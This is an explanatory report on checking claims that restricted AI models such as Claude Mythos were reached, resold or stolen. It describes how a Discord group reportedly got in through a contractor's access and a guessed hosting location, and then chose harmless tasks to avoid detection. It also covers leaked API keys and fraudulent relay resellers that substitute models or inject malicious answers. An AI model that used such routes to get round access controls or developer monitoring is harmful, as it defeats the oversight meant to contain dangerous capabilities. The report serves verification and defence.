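# Checking claims that restricted AI models have reached unauthorised users

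## Restricted models and the kinds of claim made about them

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer offers only to approved users, or to nobody outside the company. Most well-known AI systems are open to anyone who creates an account. Developers restrict a model mainly because of what it can do, especially in hacking and biology, where the skills that help a defender or a drug researcher also help an attacker. People without approval regularly claim to have gained access to such a model, to be selling access to it, or to have its files. Some of these claims are false, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which from a screenshot.

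OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. The engineer Chip Huyen doubted at the time that the delay achieved much, because others could easily replicate the work, but said it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder's history of withheld models, developers in the following years mostly tested their models, added safety measures and released them. The practice of withholding models resumed in April 2026.

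### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model in the preceding weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering and wrote working attacks for many. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to have that ability before attackers did.

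Project Glasswing gave access to the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Access here means permission to send requests. Partners could use Anthropic's own API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model running on someone else's computers, or go through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is much more limited than holding the model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow someone to run the model without the developer.

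Whether a given person was an approved user depends on the date, because the list of approved organisations changed quickly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic put the initial partners at roughly 50 and added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that, after a US export order that June, some organisations kept the preview while others lost their versions.

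A list of organisations also understates how many people have access. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access in April, and that a leak was therefore close to inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). His estimate is plausible, since 50 organisations with 40 security staff each would make 2,000 people, before counting contractors. Many contractors work in a vendor environment, meaning a contractor's or partner's systems through which approved people use a developer's model. The best-known case of unauthorised use, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made public that April, happened through a vendor environment.

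### How restriction stands in late 2026

Restricted models have become harder to tell apart from public ones. Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations and specialists. Outside those subjects, the two are nearly indistinguishable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Impressive answers presented as the work of Mythos 5.2 may therefore have come from the public model.

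Approved access has also become more common. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work, all of which include recent Mythos models. An individual bug hunter can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. That tier has no default limit on users within an organisation. Red Team Access, for firms that test defences by attacking them, allows up to 75 approved users, and Specialized Access, for work on systems such as power grids, allows up to 25. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier, so 200 organisations each using all 25 places would account for 5,000 people in that tier alone.

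Other people receive a restricted model's work without being able to prompt it. Since August 2026, Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, has been able to run Mythos 5 in the background. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the customer gets a list of flaws and suggested patches and cannot ask for anything else. Such a customer could say "we use Mythos" in good faith.

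In September, OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An earlier Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), described selective access as the strategy the leading laboratories were converging on.

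Some models have no outside users at all. Anthropic's August risk report described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of this sort (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By November, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The public knows such models by their results, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. False claims of access are easier to make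 about a model that is well known but has few users.

### Six different claims

In the spring of 2026 the word "leak" was used for three unrelated events at Anthropic. On 26 March Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left a draft blog post about Mythos in a publicly accessible database. Five days later Fortune (2026) reported that a faulty software release had exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but no weights. In April the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article used "leaked" for the actions of a group who had reportedly used Mythos. Outsiders did not obtain the model itself in any of the three events. Anyone checking a claim has to begin by establishing what the claimant (the person or group that says a restricted model has been reached, leaked or resold) is asserting.

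The weakest claim is that someone has seen the model's name. In May 2026, Analytics Insight's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Briefly Surfaces Online After Restricted Access Claims* reported that some users had noticed the label "Mythos 1" inside Claude Code. Such a claim can be true simply because a developer added a line of text to its software too early. Names of restricted models are often public anyway. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, for example, is an open catalogue page with a sample request for a model that most of its readers cannot use. A sighting may reveal a launch plan but is otherwise harmless. Kyars's blog post *Mythos* (2026) argues that a developer should treat knowing that a model exists, being able to send it requests and being able to run it as a single problem, and control all three together. This is sound advice for the developer, but a person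 judging a claim needs to consider the three separately.

Use through a real account is more serious. The requests came from an account with permission, whose owner lent it, misused it or had the password stolen. The harm depends on what the user asked for and for how long, and the developer can end the access by closing the account if it notices. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that theft of business customers' credentials is hard to detect without monitoring their traffic. One such case can also be used as evidence about others. Lindner argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The argument has some force as a judgement about how weak the access controls were, but it is not evidence that any particular state got past them.

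A reseller is a third party that sells access to a developer's model without authorisation, usually by forwarding requests through accounts it controls. Its offer is genuine only if it has a working account and passes the buyer's requests to the advertised model. Mythos 5.2 costs the account holder from $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $40 per million received, so a reseller can make more money by answering with a cheaper model. The rules of the Cyber Verification Program leave no permitted way to resell access, because serving customers without explicit approval is grounds for removal and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Real resale would be more serious than one person's misuse because it would hide many unknown users behind one approved account holder, but the developer could still cut off their access.

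Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies the other's abilities. A claim that someone has distilled a restricted model therefore implies that they collected a great many of its answers, which takes long use of one or more approved accounts. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, it is easier to collect answers from the public version, on any subject its safeguards don't restrict. The copy will be incomplete, and how dangerous it is depends on which abilities it gained, but the developer cannot withdraw it.

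Other people claim to have entered the developer's internal systems, which would require a staff member's credentials, a security flaw or an insider. Such access could be as minor as seeing a usage chart or as serious as controlling the machines that train models. Claimants often conflate it with use of the model. After the April reports, images circulated online that looked like internal dashboards showing request volumes, costs and security alerts. Botcrawl, a small security site, rightly treated these as a separate and unverified matter, because outside reporting and a response from Anthropic supported the story of use through a vendor, while nothing comparable supported the images. The two kinds of claim do merge for a model like Model 2. It has no customers, so anyone who says they used it is making a claim about Anthropic's internal systems, its staff, or somebody it let in to run tests.

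The most serious claim is that someone has the model's weights. They must have been copied, as very large files, out of closely guarded storage, and running them takes expensive hardware. Anyone with the weights could use the model with no account to close and no record at the developer, train away its refusals, and pass it on. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, a thief who took the weights behind Fable, the public one, would very likely have Mythos, the restricted one, as well. Someone who holds the weights can use the model, but even a perfect demonstration that someone can get answers from Mythos is no evidence that they hold its files.

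### Who holds which evidence

Seven parties may hold some of the evidence on a claim. The table sets out what each can usually produce.

| Party | What it can have | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Knowledge of the route; recordings, answers, files | Certainty about which model answered, if someone else supplied the access |
| Buyer | Payment records and the answers received | Any view of what lies behind the reseller's address |
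| Journalist | Interviews, documents, perhaps a live session | Server records; a verified sample of the model's answers |
| Vendor | Sign-in logs, staff lists, its own devices | Events outside its systems |
| Cloud host | Billing records and, on some services, the prompts and answers | The developer's internal records |
| Developer | Account lists, the genuine model, the text of some requests | Text stored by others; most text older than 30 days; any trace of stolen weights in use |
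| Government | Legal power to demand records; intelligence | Often, the freedom to publish what it knows |

The developer is less able to check these claims than outsiders tend to assume. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy, in force since 9 June 2026, of keeping prompts to Mythos-class models and the models' answers for 30 days. They are then deleted automatically unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. When a customer uses a model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the text stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. If a claimant waits five weeks to describe a session, the text that would confirm or refute the claim may already have been deleted, though account and billing records can survive longer.

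Privacy arrangements are moving still more of the evidence away from developers. Anthropic plans to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases, letting a business keep the monitored text in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search the text for signs of misuse, including stolen credentials, and send warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI has been testing a system with a similar aim, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this privacy, but it means a developer may sincerely report that it found nothing because its records would not contain the relevant evidence.

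Outsiders cannot get all the evidence about a claim, because each party has a reason to withhold what it knows. A claimant who explains how they got access loses that route and may face prosecution. A buyer would be admitting to paying for something illicit, and a vendor risks its contract. Cloud hosts and developers owe their customers confidentiality, and a developer that published exactly how it recognises intruders would help future intruders avoid detection.

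### Three views of what counts as proof

People can reasonably apply different standards to such scattered evidence. One is to report that access took place if the claimant demonstrates the model in front of a competent journalist or researcher who chose the tasks. Another is to treat an offer of access as a fraud until somebody shows otherwise, at least where money is involved, because access is easy to fake and buyers can hardly check it. A third is to rely on the developer's logs. The claimant submits a challenge prompt, which is a new and unique request, and the developer searches the logs for it.

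People disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. A demonstration is a good test of a claim that someone is using a model, while claims of resale call for suspicion. Searching logs works only when the requests passed through a system whose logs somebody kept, and requests to a stolen copy of the weights would never do so. People also disagree about whether a model's answers can show which model wrote them, whether a set of files can prove where it came from, and how often past claims of this kind have turned out to be true. They disagree, too, about how far to trust a company that has reasons to deny a break-in, or that accuses others on evidence it will not publish.

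## The case for accepting a witnessed demonstration

Journalists can rarely inspect a developer's records, so they often test a claim of access by asking the claimant to show them the model. Under this standard, a news outlet may publish once a source has made the model work in front of a reporter, provided that the story includes the developer's comment and attributes the claim to the source, so that readers know whose word they are relying on. The reporter does not need to be certain that the claim is true, but the evidence must be good enough that readers ought to know about it.

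### What Bloomberg saw and what its source said

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The story, by Rachel Metz, relied on documentation Bloomberg had viewed and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's statement that the person backed up the account "with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model".

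Bloomberg's staff saw screenshots and a working demonstration. They may also have seen other documents, though "documentation" may just mean the screenshots. The rest of the story came from the source.

The source worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and related software to evaluate them. Bloomberg did not name the company that provided this access, for security reasons. The other users belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search public sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. According to the source, the group combined the contractor's access with a guess about where Mythos was hosted. They based the guess on the format Anthropic had used for other models, which the source said was exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that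 helps AI developers train their models.

The source also said that the group's members wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage, and had sent Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity. According to the source, they gave it tasks such as building simple websites to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. The source added that the group could use "a slew of" other unreleased Anthropic models.

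One part of this account can be checked against outside reporting. Fortune (2026) reported on the Mercor incident on 2 April, five days before the Mythos launch, so the breach was real and the timing fits. The report does not establish that the stolen data contained Anthropic's naming format. The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken Mercor's data, and Mercor did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the gang's claims.

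Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

### Why this was enough to publish

Bloomberg had good reason to run the story. The source was risking a job, and possibly prosecution, by talking to a reporter, and no account describes the source as selling anything. People do lie for attention, especially in a community that prizes early access, but a liar would also have had to fake a working demonstration. The source also gave details that Anthropic and its contractor could check against their own records, which a hoaxer would usually avoid.

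A stricter rule requiring the developer to confirm each case would have let the developer block any story by staying silent. The contractor had no reason to volunteer the facts either. Without a report, the organisations relying on the restriction, including banks and makers of operating systems, would not have known that it might have failed. An outlet can correct an attributed report if the claim proves false.

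The claim was also unsurprising, since so many people probably had approved access. David Lindner, the security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, said that a leak grew more likely with each organisation that Anthropic let in. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it improperly, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them will.

Lindner's argument makes the story more believable, but less so than it first appears. He commented after Bloomberg had published, so his remark is not independent evidence that anything had happened. The 86% is the chance that somebody shares access, which is weak evidence about whether a particular claimant is telling the truth. Having many approved users also means that many people could put on a convincing demonstration with access they are entitled to.

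### How the story changed in retelling

Many outlets repeated the story within days, some more carefully than others. Among the more careful, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) attributed the claims to Bloomberg and its source. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* pointed out that readers had only the group's word that its intentions were harmless.

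The only reported evidence for the claim about other unreleased models was the source's word. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) presented it as a claim, but Daring Fireball stated as fact that the group regularly used other unreleased Claude models. The CyberSec Guru's *Anthropic Mythos Breach* described the "slew" of models as the "whole pipeline". It also reported that the source provided screenshots of internal system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), a detail missing from Bloomberg's sentence about the screenshots.

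Accounts of how the users got in changed too. Bloomberg's source spoke of guessing the model's "online location", which The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported as guessing its URL, or web address. That suggests anyone with the right address could have used the model, but the source had a contractor's permission. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor", although the source had said only that the Mercor data revealed a naming format. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* added that unauthorised users had exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to penetration-testing firms, which try to break into systems with permission. This fits poorly with a source who had permission as a model evaluator.

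Some retellings contain errors. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, placed both the launch and the access in February. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* dated the launch to 10 April and called Lindner "Ian". It also faulted a contractor for leaving credentials unchanged for at least 30 days after Mercor disclosed its breach, but its own dates, 31 March and 10 April, are only ten days apart.

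The accounts of the access lead back to Bloomberg, and Kyars (2026) called this chain of sources "unusually clean". But Kyars mistakenly credited The Verge and TechRadar with adding the Mercor detail, which came from Bloomberg's own source. Someone checking the claim should count all these articles as one piece of evidence and distrust any detail that appears only in a later one.

### Screenshots without a witness

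In the same week, posts under the name of ShinyHunters, a hacking group known for stealing companies' data for money, claimed access to Anthropic's internal systems. The posts came with the four dashboard images that Botcrawl treated as unverified. The images appeared to show usage figures, security alerts, a panel for managing users (with email addresses, roles and account creation dates) and a general operations dashboard (with department figures and internal targets).

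Nobody has clearly confirmed or disowned these images. *Discord hackers accessed Anthropic Mythos AI by vendor and URL guessing* attributes them to an impersonator who generated them with AI, and says unnamed researchers dismissed them as fake. It is a forum post whose writer admitted to composing it with AI. *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Breached*, by Black & White Path, treats ShinyHunters as the real author and cites unnamed analysts who thought the dashboards closely resembled those from an earlier leak at the software company Vercel. It also identifies Scott Morrison, a former Australian prime minister, as the US Treasury Secretary, so its unsourced claims deserve little trust. Neither account quotes ShinyHunters or Anthropic on whether the images were real.

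The name on the posts adds little evidence, because other people use it too. The security company Hive Pro warned in *Brand Hijack in Cybercrime* that such borrowing makes it harder to work out who carried out an attack. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) described a similar problem with a Telegram channel whose name combined those of three known hacking groups, including ShinyHunters. The channel had nearly 40,000 subscribers, and its participants repeatedly took credit for hacking the software firm Salesloft without giving any details to prove it.

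Even a genuine screenshot can mislead. In January 2026 hackers using the ShinyHunters name claimed to have full access to the systems of Resecurity, an American security company. Hackread's *ShinyHunters Claim Breach of US Cybersecurity Firm Resecurity* reports that they published images of internal dashboards, user management panels and staff communications, much like the Mythos images. Resecurity replied that the hackers had entered a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract and study intruders, and Hackread amended its article. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company had described its decoys, filled with invented accounts and transactions, in a blog post of 24 December. Because that post predates the hackers' claim, Resecurity's explanation is much more credible than a denial written afterwards. The images could therefore be authentic but show only invented data. CyberMaterial reported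 that a ShinyHunters spokesperson then distanced the group from the affair, so the hackers may also have used the name falsely.

A screenshot can also show a real system that nobody broke into. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in November that the security company CrowdStrike had fired an employee for allegedly sharing pictures of internal systems with hackers. CrowdStrike said its systems had never been compromised. In such a case, the images would be authentic but a claim of hacking would be false.

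### Labels and keys

The ShinyHunters posts offered poor evidence for a serious claim. The "Mythos 1" sightings of May 2026 were reasonable evidence, but only for the trivial claim that the label had appeared in Claude Code. To show access, a user would have had to select the label, send a request and establish that the answer came from Mythos.

A third party can help by checking which restricted models were accessible. In *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), Krebs on Security reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left an API key in code published on GitHub. An API key is a long password that a program sends with its requests. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok. GitGuardian had warned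 the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April.

GitGuardian's finding is better evidence than a demonstration by a claimant. The company sells protection against such leaks and so gained from the publicity, but it had not leaked the key, and it did not need anyone to believe its account of how it got access. Other researchers could have repeated the check while the key worked. The finding showed only what the key could open, and did not establish that a stranger had used any of the models in the two months before xAI's security team heard of the problem.

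Reporters will seldom be able to arrange such a check. The xAI key was already public, but a source like Bloomberg's would have to hand over a credential that probably identifies its owner. An outside expert who tested that credential would also be using the model without authorisation.

### What a live demonstration rules out

In a live session, the source shares a screen and types a question, and the reporter watches the answer appear. This rules out an edited image. If the source picked the question, however, the reporter may be watching a recording, or a web page programmed to return a prepared answer.

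The reporter can remove most of that doubt by choosing the questions and keeping them secret until the session begins. A good task has details nobody could have guessed. For example, the reporter could ask for a short program that follows rules they have just invented. Changing the rules halfway through makes it even harder to rely on a script. An unusual request like this can also serve as a challenge prompt if the developer later agrees to search its records.

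A source giving a demonstration needs a working model, but it could be a different model from the one they claim to have. A chat page is easy to copy, and the name at the top is only text. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because whoever runs the page can instruct it to give any name. The reporter can watch the source open the site afresh and check its address and security certificate, which ties the site to a domain name. A page hosted elsewhere should fail this check. A source who controls the computer can still tamper with what it displays, so a technically trained colleague should ideally be present.

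Difficult tasks can also help tell models apart. Building simple websites, as the group did, would be a poor test because public models could also do that in April 2026. If Bloomberg's demonstration consisted of similar tasks, it was good evidence of a working model but weak evidence that the model was Mythos. Mythos stood out most in finding software flaws. A security researcher could test that ability without touching anyone's real software by writing several small programs with hidden flaws and having the source submit them to the model.

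Suppose the best public model finds the flaw in 30% of such programs and Mythos finds it in 80%. If the demonstrated model succeeds on eight out of ten, that result is about 200 times more probable with Mythos than with the public model, assuming that each program is a separate test. The reporter would first need to run the same programs through the public models to measure their actual success rate. The reporter could also use fingerprinting, which infers a model's identity from the traits of its answers.

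Ability tests have become less useful since April, because the public Claude Fable 5.2 nearly matches Mythos 5.2 on most subjects. A reporter who wants to tell the two models apart by ability must now ask about cybersecurity or biology, where a careless test question could produce something dangerous.

### When the source is an approved user

The most serious gap in the April evidence is that an approved user could pass all of these tests honestly. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation. If that permission covered Mythos, the demonstration would have looked the same, and the story would have been about a contractor who broke the rules by showing the model to others. The claim that the access was unauthorised therefore depends on the source's account and whatever the documents contained. Anthropic did not settle the point, since it said only that it was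 investigating a report "claiming unauthorized access".

The reporter can ask to see the terms under which the source received access and find out whether the contractor was working on Mythos. A better test is to have another member of the group, with no connection to the contractor, use the model from a different computer. That would also show that access had spread. One person's demonstration cannot show that a whole group had been using Mythos, so on the published evidence, it is more likely that the source reached the model than that every detail about the other members is right.

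A session in the third week of April cannot show that the group got in on the 7th or had used the model regularly since, so those claims need separate evidence. A dated conversation history would help, particularly if the reporter picks entries at random and asks the source to open them. The source could invent entries, but faking two weeks of consistent ones takes far more work than faking a single screenshot.

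A witnessed demonstration cannot show what the group refrained from doing. Breached.company, despite its errors, rightly observed that the assurance of harmless use came from the group itself, not from Anthropic's logs. The source's explanation that members built websites to avoid detection weakens the assurance further, because any member who had tried something worse would have had the same reason to hide it.

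Closer checking creates problems for both the reporter and the source. With each extra task, the reporter asks for more unauthorised use, and each account page the source opens may reveal who they are. Publishing the exact questions could let the developer find the account in its records, so an outlet that has promised anonymity may have to withhold them. It can still tell readers who chose the tasks, whether an expert watched, and whether anyone tried the same tasks on a public model. Bloomberg's sentence about "screenshots and a live demonstration" gives none of these details.

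## The case for presuming that offers of access are fraudulent

Bloomberg's source is not known to have asked anyone for money. Other people who say they can reach a restricted model want to sell access to it, and they can profit whether or not the claim is true. A cheated buyer has little protection, because complaining means admitting to an unauthorised purchase. Some people therefore presume that any offer of access is fraudulent until the seller shows otherwise.

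This argument depends on how easy it is to make a false offer, how well the buyer can check what arrives, and how hard it is to supply the real thing, so it requires no evidence about the particular seller. Much of the evidence comes from the market in ordinary Claude access, which is older and much larger than any trade in Mythos.

### The market in ordinary Claude access

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred it to local models for writing code, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Resellers meet this demand through relays, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a relay as a server outside China that passes requests and answers between the customer and Anthropic. The customer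 pays in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app.

The discounts are very large. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that relays usually charge about ¥1 (14 cents, at seven yuan to the dollar) for tokens that would cost $1 at Anthropic's official price. Matt Lenhard, who also investigated the relay market, found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for ¥425, or about $61. The extracts from Lenhard's article posted by skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, give the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but this must be a slip, because the figures work out at ¥0.13, or less than two cents, for each dollar of credit.

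Relays can charge so little because they seldom pay full price. Qian describes operators who register accounts in bulk to collect free credit, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit discounts meant for companies and universities, or divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Some accounts are funded with stolen cards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), summarising Lenhard's findings, adds that some resellers reverse their card payments after using the service, or send customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. He calls the market "mostly a thing in China".

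The sign-in company Okta found English-language sellers working in a similar way. Okta's *free tokens for sale*, published in August 2026, describes a service called Poison Claude that charged 5–15% of the official price. Its operators said openly that they bought accounts with promotional Amazon cloud credit and spread customers' requests across them. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Another seller, Ecomagent, attributed its discounts to credits meant for startups, which at Google can reach $350,000. Okta sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, so it benefits when readers take the problem seriously, but the user counts came from the sellers' own servers.

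Somebody else usually pays for these discounts, such as the owner of a stolen card or the company that gave away the credit. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, sellers use bots to register fake accounts in large numbers and then pool the credit.

A relay is also cheap to set up. The software is free and has legitimate uses, and *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026) puts the total starting cost at about $140. The essay is anonymous and contains errors, including a reference to a nonexistent model called "GPT-5 Opus", so the figure is only a rough guide. Lenhard's findings also show competition among relays, which have price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month.

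Such low prices don't prove that the buyer is being cheated. A reseller using free credit or a stolen card pays almost nothing for genuine answers, and could make money even at Lenhard's two cents. gogoduck912 therefore goes too far in arguing that an offer of a current top model at ¥1 per dollar must be bait because nobody can profitably supply one at that price.

A bargain price is much more suspicious for a restricted model than for a public one. Someone who opens a hundred new accounts gets a hundred lots of free credit, but none of those accounts can send requests to Mythos. The models Okta found on sale at Poison Claude and Ecomagent were all publicly available versions of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's Codex. To sell Mythos, a reseller needs access to an account that Anthropic or an approved organisation has set up for it. Such accounts are scarce, and the owner may notice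 the extra use, so a reseller who has one would probably charge a premium.

### Taking payment and delivering nothing useful

The simplest fraud is to take a buyer's money and disappear. The seller needs only an advertisement, a messaging account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and the buyer usually cannot reverse the payment.

Some sellers delay discovery by delivering something that works for a while. Okta dealt with one who charged $40 for an account at an AI video company and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership when its free trial ended. BreachForums, a well-known criminal forum, had already banned this seller, who had a history of defrauding customers but was still finding new ones.

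Fraud between criminals is common enough that their forums have procedures for settling disputes. Researchers at Sophos, another security company, studied three criminal forums in 2022 and found that members had reported losing more than $2.5 million to other members in a year. The disputed amounts ranged from a few dollars to six figures. Buyers of illicit goods complain to a forum's administrators rather than the police, and the usual penalty is a ban. The Sophos total leaves out losses that victims did not report. It is also little help in estimating the proportion of offers that were false, because Sophos had no count of honest sales to compare with the complaints.

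A buyer of supposed Mythos access has particular reasons to stay silent. Many potential buyers work in security or software and could lose a job or their own Anthropic account if they complained publicly. Anthropic also closes accounts that it finds breaking its rules, so a seller who never had access can claim that the account worked until Anthropic closed it, which is hard to disprove.

### Charging for one model and serving another

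Model substitution is more profitable than disappearing with the customer's money because the customer may keep paying. The customer asks for an expensive model, and the relay sends the request to a cheaper one and changes the label on the answer. Qian reports that customers typically become suspicious only when a difficult task goes badly, and that they have "no clean way to prove it". Even the best model sometimes gives poor answers, so a poor answer doesn't prove substitution. Researchers at Germany's CISPA security centre found substitution when they tested resold services.

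A reseller with real accounts might still cheat by substituting a cheap model, because doing so can be more profitable. Suppose a customer pays $14 a month for tokens with an official price of $100. Genuine answers cost the reseller $10 in accounts, leaving a profit of $4. Answers from a cheap model cost $1, leaving $13, so cheating adds $9 that month. A customer who notices will leave, and the reseller will lose perhaps $48 in future profit (a year at $4 a month). Cheating for the month therefore pays if the chance of being noticed is below $9 divided by $48, or about 19%. The chance could easily be lower than that on routine programming tasks.

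For the same reason, some resellers would mix the genuine model with a substitute. They could send hard questions, where a bad answer would be noticed, to the genuine model and easy ones to the substitute. A buyer who tests the service once with a difficult problem would then get a misleading result.

The temptation to supply a substitute is greater when the model is restricted. A reseller without an approved account cannot profit honestly from Mythos, so it has no honest income to lose if a customer leaves. Customers are also less likely to notice the substitution. Programmers who use Claude Opus every day may sense that something is wrong with a substitute for it, but hardly any customers have used the real Mythos.

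Relays can also overcharge without changing the model. Anthropic charges less for text it has already processed in a customer's earlier requests, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses that saving. Qian notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether the extra charges come from this switching or from deliberate padding. Either way, the real discount can be smaller than advertised. If a task uses three times as many tokens through a relay, a price of 14 cents on the dollar becomes 42 cents.

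### Buyers' prompts and passwords

A relay operator can read everything that passes through the server. For a programmer, that may include private source code, the instructions given to the model and the finished work. Qian calls the sale of these records a third source of profit, after the markup on access and the savings from substitution. Several Chinese developers told her that selling the records was the main source of profit and that cheap tokens were only a way to attract customers.

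The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Qian says nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell their customers' records, or to whom. She did find collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where the answers came from. They could have come from relays or from people who used Claude directly. There is a potential market for such records, since answers from a strong model are useful for distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of carrying out through fake accounts.

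Customers' records could be worth more to a seller of Mythos access, even if the access is fake. People want Mythos largely because it finds software flaws, so they are likely to submit code they hope to attack or defend. A fraudster who passes off a free model as Mythos still receives that code and any passwords left in it. The buyer cannot see the seller copying the code, and the seller can profit from the copy long after the sale.

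Some operators also tamper with the answers. gogoduck912 describes a study by a team led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, which tested 428 relay services, 400 of them free. Nine (about 2%) inserted malicious material into answers, and 17 (about 4%) touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Even one altered answer could seriously harm a customer who lets an AI agent run commands without approval.

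A thief can defraud people without running a relay by setting up a lookalike site, which copies a company's name and design so that visitors will type in a password, pay a fee or install a program. The operator needs only a domain name and a copied page. People waiting for a restricted model make good targets because they are expecting an invitation, and most have never seen the genuine sign-in page. Anyone who entered an existing Claude password on such a site would also be giving the thief an account to resell, which could then be used in another fraud. The victim might not connect the theft with the site, particularly if the site said only that access was not available yet.

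After a major launch, security companies often count newly registered domains that contain the product's name. These counts show that many people hope to profit from the name, but they don't measure how many people have been defrauded. The companies that publish them often sell protection against lookalike sites, and speculators, critics and trademark owners also register similar names. A suspicious domain can also lead to a working service. Poison Claude ran part of its operation from a domain that contained "claudeopus" but did not belong to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic, put a phishing warning in front of the service's main site after Okta reported it, but Okta also found that the service passed its customers' prompts to Anthropic.

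### Attention and ransom

Some people make false claims to gain an audience. On 5 June 2026, while people were waiting for a new version of Mythos, TestingCatalog's *anthropic started red teaming new mythos models first results* (2026) collected social media posts showing images and 3D scenes that the new model had supposedly made. One poster called their example "one of the first confirmed public outputs from Mythos". Another invited readers to join a chat server for more tests. TestingCatalog added that nobody had independently confirmed any of this.

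Those posts may have been honest, but faking one would require only a good picture from a public model and a caption. The attention a post attracts can later earn the poster money through subscriptions, advertising or sales. Few readers could check the picture, because they would need access to Mythos to compare it. A poster who turns out to be wrong can say they were passing on a rumour.

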